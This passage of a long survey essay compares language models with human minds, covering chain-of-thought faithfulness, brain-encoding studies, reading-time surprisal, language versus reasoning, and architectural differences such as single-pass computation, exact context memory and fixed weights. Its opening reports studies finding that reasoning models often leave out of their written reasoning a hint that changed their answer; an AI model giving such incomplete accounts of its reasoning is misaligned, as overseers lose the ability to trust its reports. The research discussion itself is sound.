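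Reasoning models report such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were often longer than those that included it, so a detailed explanation wasn't more likely to be complete. Both models are now old, and a hint in a multiple-choice question is an unusually easy influence to leave out.

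A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, and it can also include steps that had no effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether its answer changed. On some tasks it often did, while on others the model gave much the same answers regardless of the changes. Similarly, in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems, written steps helped most when the model couldn't hold the results internally. Written reasoning is better evidence of a model's process on problems it can't solve unless it writes out the steps.

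## Does a model's activity resemble activity in the human brain?

Neuroscientists can compare language models with the brain by recording people's brain activity during a story, running the same story through a model, and checking whether the model's activity predicts the brain's. This comparison is rougher than the method Lindsey and colleagues used to trace how Haiku computed a sum, but nobody can trace a thought that way through a living brain.

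### How the comparison works

People read or listen to a text while a machine records their brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, about once every two seconds. Surgeons place electrodes directly on the brains of some people with epilepsy. The electrodes cover less of the brain than fMRI but track its activity on a scale of milliseconds.

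The researchers then give the model the same text and save the vector *h* that one of its layers produces for each word or sentence. For every voxel or electrode, they fit a regression to part of the data:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *ŷ* is the predicted brain activity, and *w* and *b* are the fitted parameters. The researchers use the formula to predict activity for text they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation *r* between predicted and recorded activity.

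No model could reach a correlation of 1, because brain recordings are noisy. Researchers estimate the highest achievable correlation from how well one recording predicts another, either from the same person or from someone else who heard the same text. They then divide by this ceiling. If the model's correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.4, the score is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.4} = 0.75$$

or 75% of the ceiling. Some researchers square the correlations first, to compare shares of the variation explained, which gives 0.09/0.16, or 56%. Without any correction for noise, the model explains 9% of the variation in the recording. All three figures describe the same result.

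The regression is a kind of probe, so a good score shows that the model's activity carries information related to the brain's activity, but not that the model and the brain use that information in the same way.

### The founding results

*The Neural Architecture of Language* (Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021), the most cited study of this kind, compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, did best, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variation not attributed to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, too, understands language partly by predicting it. Even untrained models did surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer design itself might be brain-like.

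Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tested for prediction more directly. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. On average, 28% of people guessed a given word correctly. The group's most common guess was right for about 37% of words, and GPT-2's top guess was right for about 36%, usually the same ones.

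Nine patients with implanted electrodes then simply listened to the podcast. The researchers used a vector for each word to predict the patients' brain activity, and their predictions were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain and GPT-2 both predict upcoming words, register surprise when a prediction fails, and represent words according to their context. They added that the internal mechanisms differ.

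### A good score without any language

Researchers have since found that much simpler explanations can account for many of these scores. One problem is how the data is split for training and testing. Suppose a passage about beekeeping has four sentences, and the regression is fitted to three of them and tested on the other. Brain activity drifts slowly, so activity during the test sentence will resemble activity during its neighbours. The regression can therefore predict it without any information about bees. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled their data in a way that allowed this.

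*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with a baseline that contains no words. The baseline gives similar vectors to items from the same passage or story, and unrelated vectors to items from different ones. On shuffled data, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, in all three of Schrimpf's datasets. When the researchers held back whole passages instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL still scored above zero, but among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction was no longer significantly linked to better prediction of brain activity.

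Even with properly divided data, simple properties of the text explained most of the model's remaining ability to predict brain activity. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, using fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. They compared GPT-2 XL with each sentence's position in its passage, its number of words, and fixed word vectors, which represent "bat" the same way in a sentence about baseball and one about caves.

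| Information in the regression | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.4% |
| Sentence position and length | 2.2% |
| Position, length and fixed word vectors | 3.2% |
| The same, plus word senses and grammatical structure | 3.5% |
| All of the above, plus GPT-2 XL | 3.8% |

These figures are not corrected for noise, so they are all low. GPT-2 XL added little beyond the simpler information. The untrained version added nothing beyond position and length, so this dataset no longer supports the idea that the transformer design is inherently brain-like.

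However, word position may also track comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues point out that in one of the datasets, brain activity rises over the course of a sentence as people build up its meaning. A regression that uses only word position would therefore predict activity that reflects comprehension.

Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's co-authors, responded to an earlier version of the critique in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that shuffling had undermined important results, but warned against dismissing the whole field. Most groups he checked had divided their data properly. Schrimpf's datasets were also small, with ten, five and five participants, and two used short or isolated texts. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people. The published critique accepts much of this. It reports that only one of 28 studies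 using other datasets had shuffled them, and that studies with longer stories and more data often find the link.

### Does the brain predict the next word?

Even if the link is real, it might not mean that the brain predicts words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, note that a model's middle layers usually match the brain best, although its last layers carry the most information about the next word. They suggest that learning to predict text leads a model to discover broadly useful features of language, and that the brain represents some of the same features for its own purposes.

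The brain activity that Goldstein and colleagues found before each word also has another explanation. Anyone who hears "Holmes" can guess that the previous word was "Sherlock", so a vector for "Holmes" could help a regression predict activity that was a response to "Sherlock". In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sequence of word vectors and with the sound of the speech, neither of which can anticipate upcoming words. The regression could still predict both before a word began, and usually did so better for predictable words, as it had with brain recordings. For the sound, the effect remained even after the researchers removed from each word's vector everything that the preceding word's vector could account for.

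The brain may still make predictions, but this shows that its activity before a word is weak evidence of them. An unexpected word also produces a well-known electrical response about 400 milliseconds later, but Schönmann and colleagues note that this might reflect the effort of fitting the word into the sentence rather than a failed prediction.

### What the match is evidence of

The most recent studies still find a match between model and brain activity, but disagree about what it means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predicted brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither how surprising the words were nor how far each layer compressed its information could explain how well that layer predicted brain activity. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language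 Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the match remains when researchers greatly reduce the number of values in the model's vectors, so it isn't just a result of the regression having thousands of values to choose from.

Researchers agree less on whether a model's layers correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with fMRI recordings and concluded that better models have a more brain-like hierarchy of layers. The three-language study found that the match depended much less on layer depth than such accounts imply.

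*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a stricter standard. To pass, a model had to beat controls such as random vectors and its own activity shifted in time, reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain and another, and come reasonably close to the noise ceiling. It also had to do worse in the expected places when Jia removed particular information from it. None of 146 comparisons passed. But the raw correlation was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons of prediction scores, which suggests this analysis was poor at finding even the simple match that other groups report. On one of the three main datasets, a human brain also failed the test of similarity to other human brains. These results support the demand for better controls more than the conclusion that no match exists.

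*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes one of the few experiments to deliberately change how closely models' activity matches brain activity. The researchers trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well, then compared them with similar brain-aligned models on more than 200 language tasks. The models trained to predict brain activity poorly did worse, especially on meaning and grammar. So the information that models share with brains seems to help them use language, although the experiment doesn't show that models and brains process language by the same steps.

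Some of that shared information isn't specific to language. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* reports that a language model's vectors for picture captions match activity in the visual areas of people looking at the pictures. Vectors for whole captions matched better than averages of the vectors for separate words, so the relations between the words mattered too. The people were looking at pictures and the model was processing text, so they can hardly have reached these representations by the same process, but both representations contain information about what is in the picture.

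### Surprise and reading times

Reading speed provides a simpler comparison, which needs no scanner. People read more slowly when a word is hard to predict. Researchers measure unpredictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the word:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is the training loss for a single token, measured in bits. In the earlier example about what the Earth revolves around, "sun", "star" and "moon" have surprisals of 0.24, 3.1 and 4.6 bits, so readers should spend longest on "moon". To test a model, researchers check whether its surprisals improve predictions of reading times that already account for factors such as word length and frequency.

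As language models improved, they at first predicted reading times better, then worse. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler tested families of models that differed in size. The larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. In particular, they underestimated how long people spend on names. Suppose an article mentions an obscure treaty and the town where negotiators signed it. A small model might give the town's name a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal. A large model that has memorized the fact might give it 1 in 4, or 2 bits. Most readers haven't memorized the fact, so they slow down at the name, as the small model's higher surprisal predicts.

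In *To Model Human Linguistic Prediction, Make LLMs Less Superhuman* (2026), Oh and Tal Linzen therefore propose limiting models' memory, the opposite of what developers usually want. They argue that models retain too many facts and training examples and recall the earlier words of a text too exactly. With more human-like memory, models should have trouble predicting the same words that people do.

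There is some evidence that this works for memory of the text. Christian Clark, Oh and Schuler trained models with a penalty on attention to distant words, and reported in 2025 that this improved their predictions of reading times. The penalty changes the attention weights to

$$a_{ij} \propto e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} \;-\; m(i-j)}$$

where *m* sets how quickly attention fades. With *m* = 0.1, a word 20 positions back gets a weight *e*^−2 times what it would otherwise have had relative to the current word, or about 14%.

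Surprisal also misses some kinds of difficulty. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "fell". Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues gave similarly misleading sentences to 2,000 people and found in 2024 that surprisal greatly underestimated the delay. Recovering from a wrong interpretation evidently takes people time that next-word probabilities don't capture. A model's predictions can therefore match many of our expectations about words without showing how we revise a sentence we have misread.

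### Language without thought, and thought without language

Most comparisons between models and the brain focus on the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Researchers locate it in each person by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. It responds to speech and writing, but very little to arithmetic, logic puzzles or music. Reasoning and thinking about other people's minds rely mostly on other networks.

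Brain injuries provide stronger evidence of this separation, because they show what people can do when the language network no longer works. *Agrammatic but Numerate* (Rosemary Varley and colleagues, 2005) describes three men with extensive damage to this network. They had severe difficulty with grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the order of the steps depends on the structure of the whole expression. In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, who could pass false-belief tests. These cases show that adults can reason after losing most of their language, but not that such abilities could develop without it, because the men had all learned to speak before they were injured.

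Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this separation to language models in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). They call knowledge of a language's rules and regularities formal linguistic competence, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Someone who speaks well but can't work out whether the keys will fit in an envelope is lacking in functional competence. They concluded that models had largely mastered formal competence but had patchy functional competence.

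Brain comparisons fit this distinction. The forum post *language models resemble more than just language cortex* describes research in which models' match with the brain's language network peaked fairly early in training, while their functional performance kept improving. So a good match is evidence about how a model represents language, but little evidence about how it reasons.

### What this means for judging a mind by conversation

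In everyday life, fluent speech is a good sign of thought because the two nearly always occur together in healthy adults. Turing's argument from consistency relies on this connection. Aphasia shows that the two can occur separately even in people, and there is no reason to expect them to occur together in a machine trained mainly to continue text. Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring that a system thinks well because it uses language well, and against denying that a model has mastered a language because it reasons badly.

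A conversational test measures functional abilities as well as formal competence, because keeping up a conversation in character takes both. But the San Diego judges mostly made small talk, so a pass is strong evidence of formal competence and of some social and conversational skill, and weak evidence of the other abilities that Mahowald and colleagues count as functional.

Their assessment of what models could do quickly became outdated. Keller and Eisenmann point to gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires solving unfamiliar problems in algebra, geometry and number theory. Critics can no longer cite poor reasoning in general as a reason to deny that the best models think. But these gains don't make conversation a better test of reasoning, because the evidence for them comes from mathematics problems and other tasks that require reasoning. Much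 of the improvement also came from extra training on solving problems, as one would expect if learning to write fluently doesn't by itself teach a system to reason well.

The gains also don't show that models reason as people do, though some patterns are similar. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found in *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (2025) that, across seven kinds of task, models wrote longer chains of thought for the problems that took people longer. Pretraining on finished text doesn't obviously explain this resemblance. But a problem that needs more steps will take almost any solver longer, so two different methods could produce the same pattern.

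## Which differences between a transformer and a brain would count against human-like cognition?

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and needs sleep. A language model runs on racks of chips that use far more power and never sleep. Nobody would deny that a machine thinks because it is heavier than a brain, so a list of differences settles nothing until someone explains why a particular one matters. Four questions help with this:

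1. What does the feature do for people?
2. Does a model's lack of it show in what the model does?
3. Can the model get the same result in another way?
4. If not, does that count against cognition of any kind, or only against cognition like ours?

People who have lost a feature of the brain can help show whether a given kind of thinking requires it. Varley's patients could do arithmetic after losing most of their grammar, so arithmetic doesn't need an intact language network. Even when people can manage without a feature, its absence from a model may still make the model's cognition unlike ours, in pattern or in process.

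### One pass through the layers

When someone looks at a picture, activity spreads through a series of visual areas in the cortex within about a tenth of a second, and the later areas send signals back to the earlier ones, which adjust their activity. This feedback seems to help with difficult pictures. In 2019, Kohitij Kar and colleagues collected pictures that people and monkeys recognized easily but that the artificial networks of the time, which had no feedback, got wrong. In the monkeys' visual cortex, the activity that identified the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for ones the networks got right. The researchers took the delay as a sign of feedback.

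A transformer has no such return path. For each token, activity goes through the layers once, from bottom to top. Attention lets a later position use what earlier positions have computed, but each layer receives only the output of the layer below. In LLaMa-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, a result that first appears at layer 100 can therefore affect later positions only from layer 101 upwards. To reach the bottom layers, it has to leave the network as a token and come back in as input. LLaMa picks each token from about 128,000 options, so a token carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000).

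A shell game shows why this might matter. Someone puts a ball under one of five cups, gives you a written list of swaps, and asks where the ball ends up. If the ball was at position *q*ᵢ₋₁ before swap *σ*ᵢ, its new position is

$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, \sigma_i)$$

where *δ* is the rule for what a swap does. Computer scientists call a system that works like this a finite-state machine. You can play the game with one finger, moving it once for each swap.

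*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on proofs that no transformer, whatever its weights, can track five cups through lists of swaps of every length if it has to answer straight after reading the list. The proofs assume that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, provided the layers can get wider as the input gets longer. It includes some problems that look sequential, such as finding out whether the number of swaps was odd or even. A network can do that by counting all the swaps at once, but there is apparently no such shortcut for tracking five cups.

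The limit disappears if the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, because it can then use each token "as a kind of recurrent state". Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t*(*n*) the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. Leaving out constant factors,

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

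The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine can solve in *t*(*n*) steps, and a Turing machine with a memory of about *t*(*n*) + log *n* symbols can solve every problem in the set.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve in theory |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably excludes the five cups |
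| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and probably not whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the five cups |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists on the map, among other problems |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

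The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also depend on a simplified form of attention and a small change to the standard design. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, so the benefit of writing out steps doesn't depend on increasing precision. The negative results concern inputs of unlimited length, and a deep network might handle every shell game of realistic length.

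The limit may still affect behaviour. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a study in which GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps. But the limit doesn't explain every failure on long inputs. The models that Bie and colleagues tested made more mistakes in addition as the numbers got longer, and depth can't be the reason, because a circuit of fixed depth can add two numbers of any length.

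People can't follow fifty swaps at a glance either. They need time for each step, much as a model needs tokens. A reasoning model that writes out its steps therefore recovers much of what recurrence provides, although it has to put the ball's position into words, while a person can update it silently. Researchers have also built transformers that run the same layers several times before producing a token, so a language model doesn't have to be limited to a single pass. The missing feedback counts against a human-like process, especially when a model answers immediately, but it is a poor reason to deny that the model has any cognition.

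### Exact memory for a long text

Lin distinguishes three places where a system built on a language model can keep information: the model's weights, the text in its context, and an external store such as a database. The context is the closest equivalent of human working memory, but its capacity is very different. If a text fits in the context, attention gives the model direct access to every token. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, describe this as effectively perfect memory for long sequences of words.

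People can keep only three or four items in mind at once. They get around the limit by grouping, so that 1, 9, 4 and 5 become one item for anyone who recognizes the year. They also discard the wording of what they hear. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, people listened to a passage and then judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When they had heard another 80 syllables after the original sentence, they still noticed changes in meaning but mostly missed changes in wording that kept the meaning.

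Limits on human memory may have shaped language. Words that depend on each other tend to occur close together, which linguists call information locality. One proposed explanation is that people process speech as it arrives and can't hold much of it in memory. Kallini and Potts suggest weakening models' memory to see whether the models then prefer languages with this property more strongly.

A model's better memory shows in its behaviour. Centaur recalled 256 digits where people manage about seven, and Clark, Oh and Schuler's models predicted reading times better when their attention to distant words faded. Developers can add such a limit, so this is among the easier differences to remove. The difference counts against a human-like pattern of successes and failures, but a good memory is no evidence against thought. The Russian journalist Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the psychologist Alexander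 Luria studied for many years, could repeat long lists of words years after hearing them. He found some texts hard to follow because every word called up a vivid image, but nobody concluded that he couldn't think.

### Learning after training

Children can learn something about a word from hearing it once or twice. In 1978, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett described an experiment in which a teacher asked three- and four-year-olds to bring her "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The chromium tray was olive green. Many of the children worked out that "chromium" was a colour, and some still remembered something about the word a week or more later.

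A language model passes the first half of this test easily. If a user writes that "chromium" means olive green, the model can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. But its weights don't change, so the new meaning is gone when the next conversation begins. Lin warns that users put too much trust in this kind of apparent learning. A five-minute conversational test can't expose the difference, but a judge probably could by teaching both contestants a new card game on Monday and playing it with them on Friday.

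Many products add an external memory by saving notes about a conversation and later putting the relevant ones back into the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code around a model its harness, and the model plus the harness an agentic system. Such a system remembers the user, but the model itself doesn't change. Notes also work better for facts than for skills. A note that a user likes short proofs can shorten the next proof, but a thousand notes about proofs won't give a model the skill that a student gets from writing a thousand proofs.

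Developers could instead keep updating the weights, but training on new material tends to damage what a network learned earlier. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). When they trained all of a small model's weights on new facts, its score on general questions fell by 89%. Training only a small set of added weights reduced the drop to 71%. They also gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. The model learned the facts equally well, and its score on the general questions fell by 11%.

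In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then learn from them. When the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it, its accuracy rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it studied more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones. These methods narrow the gap, but they don't yet let a system learn from each day and keep what matters, as a person does.

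In 1953, a surgeon trying to cure Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of his hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. Afterwards, Molaison could remember almost nothing that happened to him for longer than a few minutes. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. So a mind can think without forming lasting memories of events, and the inability to form them seems to be weak evidence against human-like cognition.

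The comparison has limits, because Molaison had learned normally for 27 years and kept some ability to learn afterwards. Over several days, he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each time he had forgotten practising. A model with fixed weights lacks even that ability. Its inability to learn from experience is one of the clearest ways its cognition differs from ours, though it doesn't rule out cognition.

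### A hundred million words

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. The ratio is about

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{10^8} = 150{,}000$$

A token is often only part of a word, so the ratio in words is closer to 110,000. At 7 million words a year, a child would need about 1.6 million years to hear as many words.

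This comparison exaggerates what a model needs for language alone, because LLaMA also learned programming, many languages and a vast number of facts, which no child does. The BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, is a fairer test. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, including children's books, conversations, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

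*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results of the first three competitions and related studies. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people give the expected answer on nearly 90% of the pairs, and a group's majority answer matches it on 96%. So a network with no built-in grammar can learn a good deal of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears.

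The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider most revealing. To turn "the boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb and produce "is the boy who sleeping can swim?" Children hear few sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they learn the right one. Noam Chomsky and others have argued from cases like this that children must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, small models performed barely above chance on forming questions, even after training on 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models haven't refuted Chomsky's argument, but that the failures don't prove it either.

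The models also got far more repetition than children do. A child hears a remark once, while the winner of the 2023 competition went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words in total. That model did better overall than Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. Warstadt and colleagues point out that people replay some experiences in memory, but they accept that hundreds of repetitions aren't realistic. The organizers now allow ten passes through the data. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalizations from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet in a cognitively plausible way.

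Training models on text closer to what children hear doesn't reliably help. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues see this as a sign that models learn differently from children, since an accurate model of a child should benefit from a child's input. That inference is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to children matters even for children, and Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it. Transcripts also leave out the pointing and shared attention that accompany a parent's words.

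Evolution may have prepared children to learn language, as training on trillions of tokens prepares a model to use it, but it can't have supplied the same kind of detail. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 6.2 billion bits, and most of them have nothing to do with the brain. LLaMa's weights take up about a thousand times as many bits. But a genome can make a grammar easier to learn without storing it, because a few well-chosen biases could rule out most of the wrong grammars.

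Transformers need far more data than people do, which counts against the idea that they learn in a human-like way. This is little evidence about how the trained model works, since two people can play chess equally well even if one needed ten times as many lessons. But it does affect how to interpret a model's successes, because the more text a model was trained on, the more likely it is that an impressive answer resembles something in that text.

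### Languages that nobody could speak

Another way to compare learners is to look at what they can't learn. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that a model would then have to match people's failures rather than their successes. In a 2023 article in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. If they are right, the models lack a constraint that, on Chomsky's view, defines human language.

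Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission*. They altered the sentences in the BabyLM text in various ways and trained small GPT-2 models on each version. The table shows some of these alterations, slightly simplified, applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf".

| Rule | Result | How hard it was for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each sentence at random | messy bookshelf his very He cleans | Hardest |
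| Use one arbitrary order for each sentence length | He messy very his bookshelf cleans | Next hardest |
| Rearrange within groups of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Slightly harder than English |
| Reverse the sentence | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Slightly harder than English |
| Put the verb's ending four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf s | Barely harder than English |

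English was the easiest language in every comparison. GPT-2 also predicted the verb's ending better when it was in its normal place than when it came four words later. Kallini and colleagues suggest that models share people's preference for information locality, and they reject the claim that models can't distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

The hardest version is weak evidence for this, because it would be hard for any learner. Ten different words can appear in 10! orders, so random shuffling adds up to

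$$\log_2 10! \approx 21.8 \text{ bits}$$

of pure noise to a ten-word sentence. The other rules are reversible. Nothing gets lost when someone reverses a sentence, and the reversed sentence is exactly as probable in the new language as the original was in English. A learner with no preferences and unlimited data would find the two languages equally predictable. Any difference between them therefore tells us about the learner, and for these languages the differences were mostly small.

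Bowers and Mitchell (2025) make a related objection in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They argue that the arbitrary orders were hard because GPT-2 had to learn a separate order for every sentence length. Any learner does badly on some kinds of data, so they see nothing human-like in these failures. Their main evidence is that GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which people supposedly couldn't do. They also argue that *Anything Goes?* (2025), which compared real and impossible versions of several languages, shows the same mixture of hard and easy cases.

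Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the comparison with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six alterations of each. In 28 of the 54 comparisons, GPT-2 learned the real language more easily. If it had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still be very likely, because only an exact 27–27 split is more even:

$$1 - \binom{54}{27}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{54} \approx 0.89$$

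Within that total, swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, while reversing whole sentences did so in only two. The results are less certain than those of Kallini and colleagues, who trained five copies of GPT-2 on each version. Ziv and colleagues appear to have trained only one, since they report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour a run. They also used different text, a different tokenizer and different training settings from Kallini and colleagues. They acknowledge that these choices might have changed the result, but argue that if ease of learning explained which languages exist, it shouldn't depend on such details.

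A small study from February 2026, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, reached the opposite conclusion. GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, a much larger gap than Kallini and colleagues found for reversal. This study, too, had only one run per condition.

The experiments suggest that GPT-2 has a mild bias toward keeping related words together, but can still learn languages that linguists consider impossible for people. Kallini and Potts note that raising children with only an impossible language would be deeply unethical, so nobody knows how badly they would learn it. Adults can learn artificial rules that depend on counting words, though brain scans suggest that they use partly different regions for these than for natural language. If children really can't learn impossible languages, GPT-2's success counts against a human-like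 way of learning. It doesn't count against cognition in general, because being able to learn more languages is little evidence of lacking a mind. All these experiments used GPT-2, and larger models may behave differently.

### Does a mind need living tissue?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that an octopus can surely feel pain although its nervous system is very different from ours, so pain can't simply be a particular state of a human brain. The same reasoning would allow a belief or a plan to exist in silicon.

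In a well-known thought experiment that supports this view, surgeons replace the neurons in a woman's brain one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and it would be odd to say that any particular replacement stopped her thinking.

However, a functionalist can accept that silicon could think and still deny that GPT-5 does. Unlike the chips in this story, a language model doesn't copy the organization of a particular brain, and a functionalist can argue that the steps inside it don't play the roles that thinking requires.

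The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the opposing view in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive. The same program can run on different computers, but a brain has no clear boundary between the program and the material. Neurons also have to keep themselves alive, and there is evidence that some fire partly to clear away their own metabolic waste. A chip that copied everything a neuron does might therefore need a metabolism too. Like Searle, Seth adds that simulating a process doesn't always reproduce it.

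Seth's point about metabolism is a good reason to doubt that the replacement surgery is possible even in principle. But it doesn't show that waste disposal has any role in understanding a sentence or adding 36 and 59. Searle left the same gap when he appealed to the brain's causal powers. Seth's conclusion is also about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence, so someone could accept it and still think that a machine without feelings can reason. Since likeness in process doesn't depend on the material, the lack of living tissue doesn't by itself count against human-like cognition.

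### When the wiring is the criterion

In some theories of consciousness, a system's architecture determines whether it is conscious. According to recurrent processing theory, which Victor Lamme developed for vision, the first wave of activity through the visual areas is unconscious, and a person sees something consciously only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A transformer's single pass would correspond to the unconscious first wave. The transformer does read back each token it writes, but whether this counts as the right kind of feedback is open to dispute.

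Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory assigns a system an amount of consciousness, Φ (phi), based on how much its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A network that sends signals in only one direction has a Φ of zero. The theory applies to the physical machine, not the program, so supporters expect an ordinary computer to have almost no consciousness even if it runs a perfect simulation of a brain.

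These theories concern experience, and a model could fail their criteria without losing any of its abilities. Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that for any network with feedback, someone could in principle build a larger one without feedback that gives the same outputs for any limited period. If feedback makes a system conscious, we couldn't tell from a conversation which of the two networks is conscious. The theories also couldn't show that the network without feedback can't reason, since it would solve the same problems.

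For each difference, the table lists answers to the last three of the four questions, with two columns for the fourth. Its verdicts on cognition do not cover experience.

| Difference | Does it show in behaviour? | Can a model get the same function another way? | Against any cognition? | Against human-like cognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback within a single pass | Probably, on long chains of steps without written working | Largely, by writing out steps or repeating layers | No | Yes, in process, most of all for immediate answers |
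| Exact memory of the context | Yes, in recall and predictions of reading times | Yes, if developers limit attention | No | Yes, in pattern |
| Fixed weights after training | Yes, over days or weeks | Partly, through context, stored notes and experimental updates | No | Yes, strongly |
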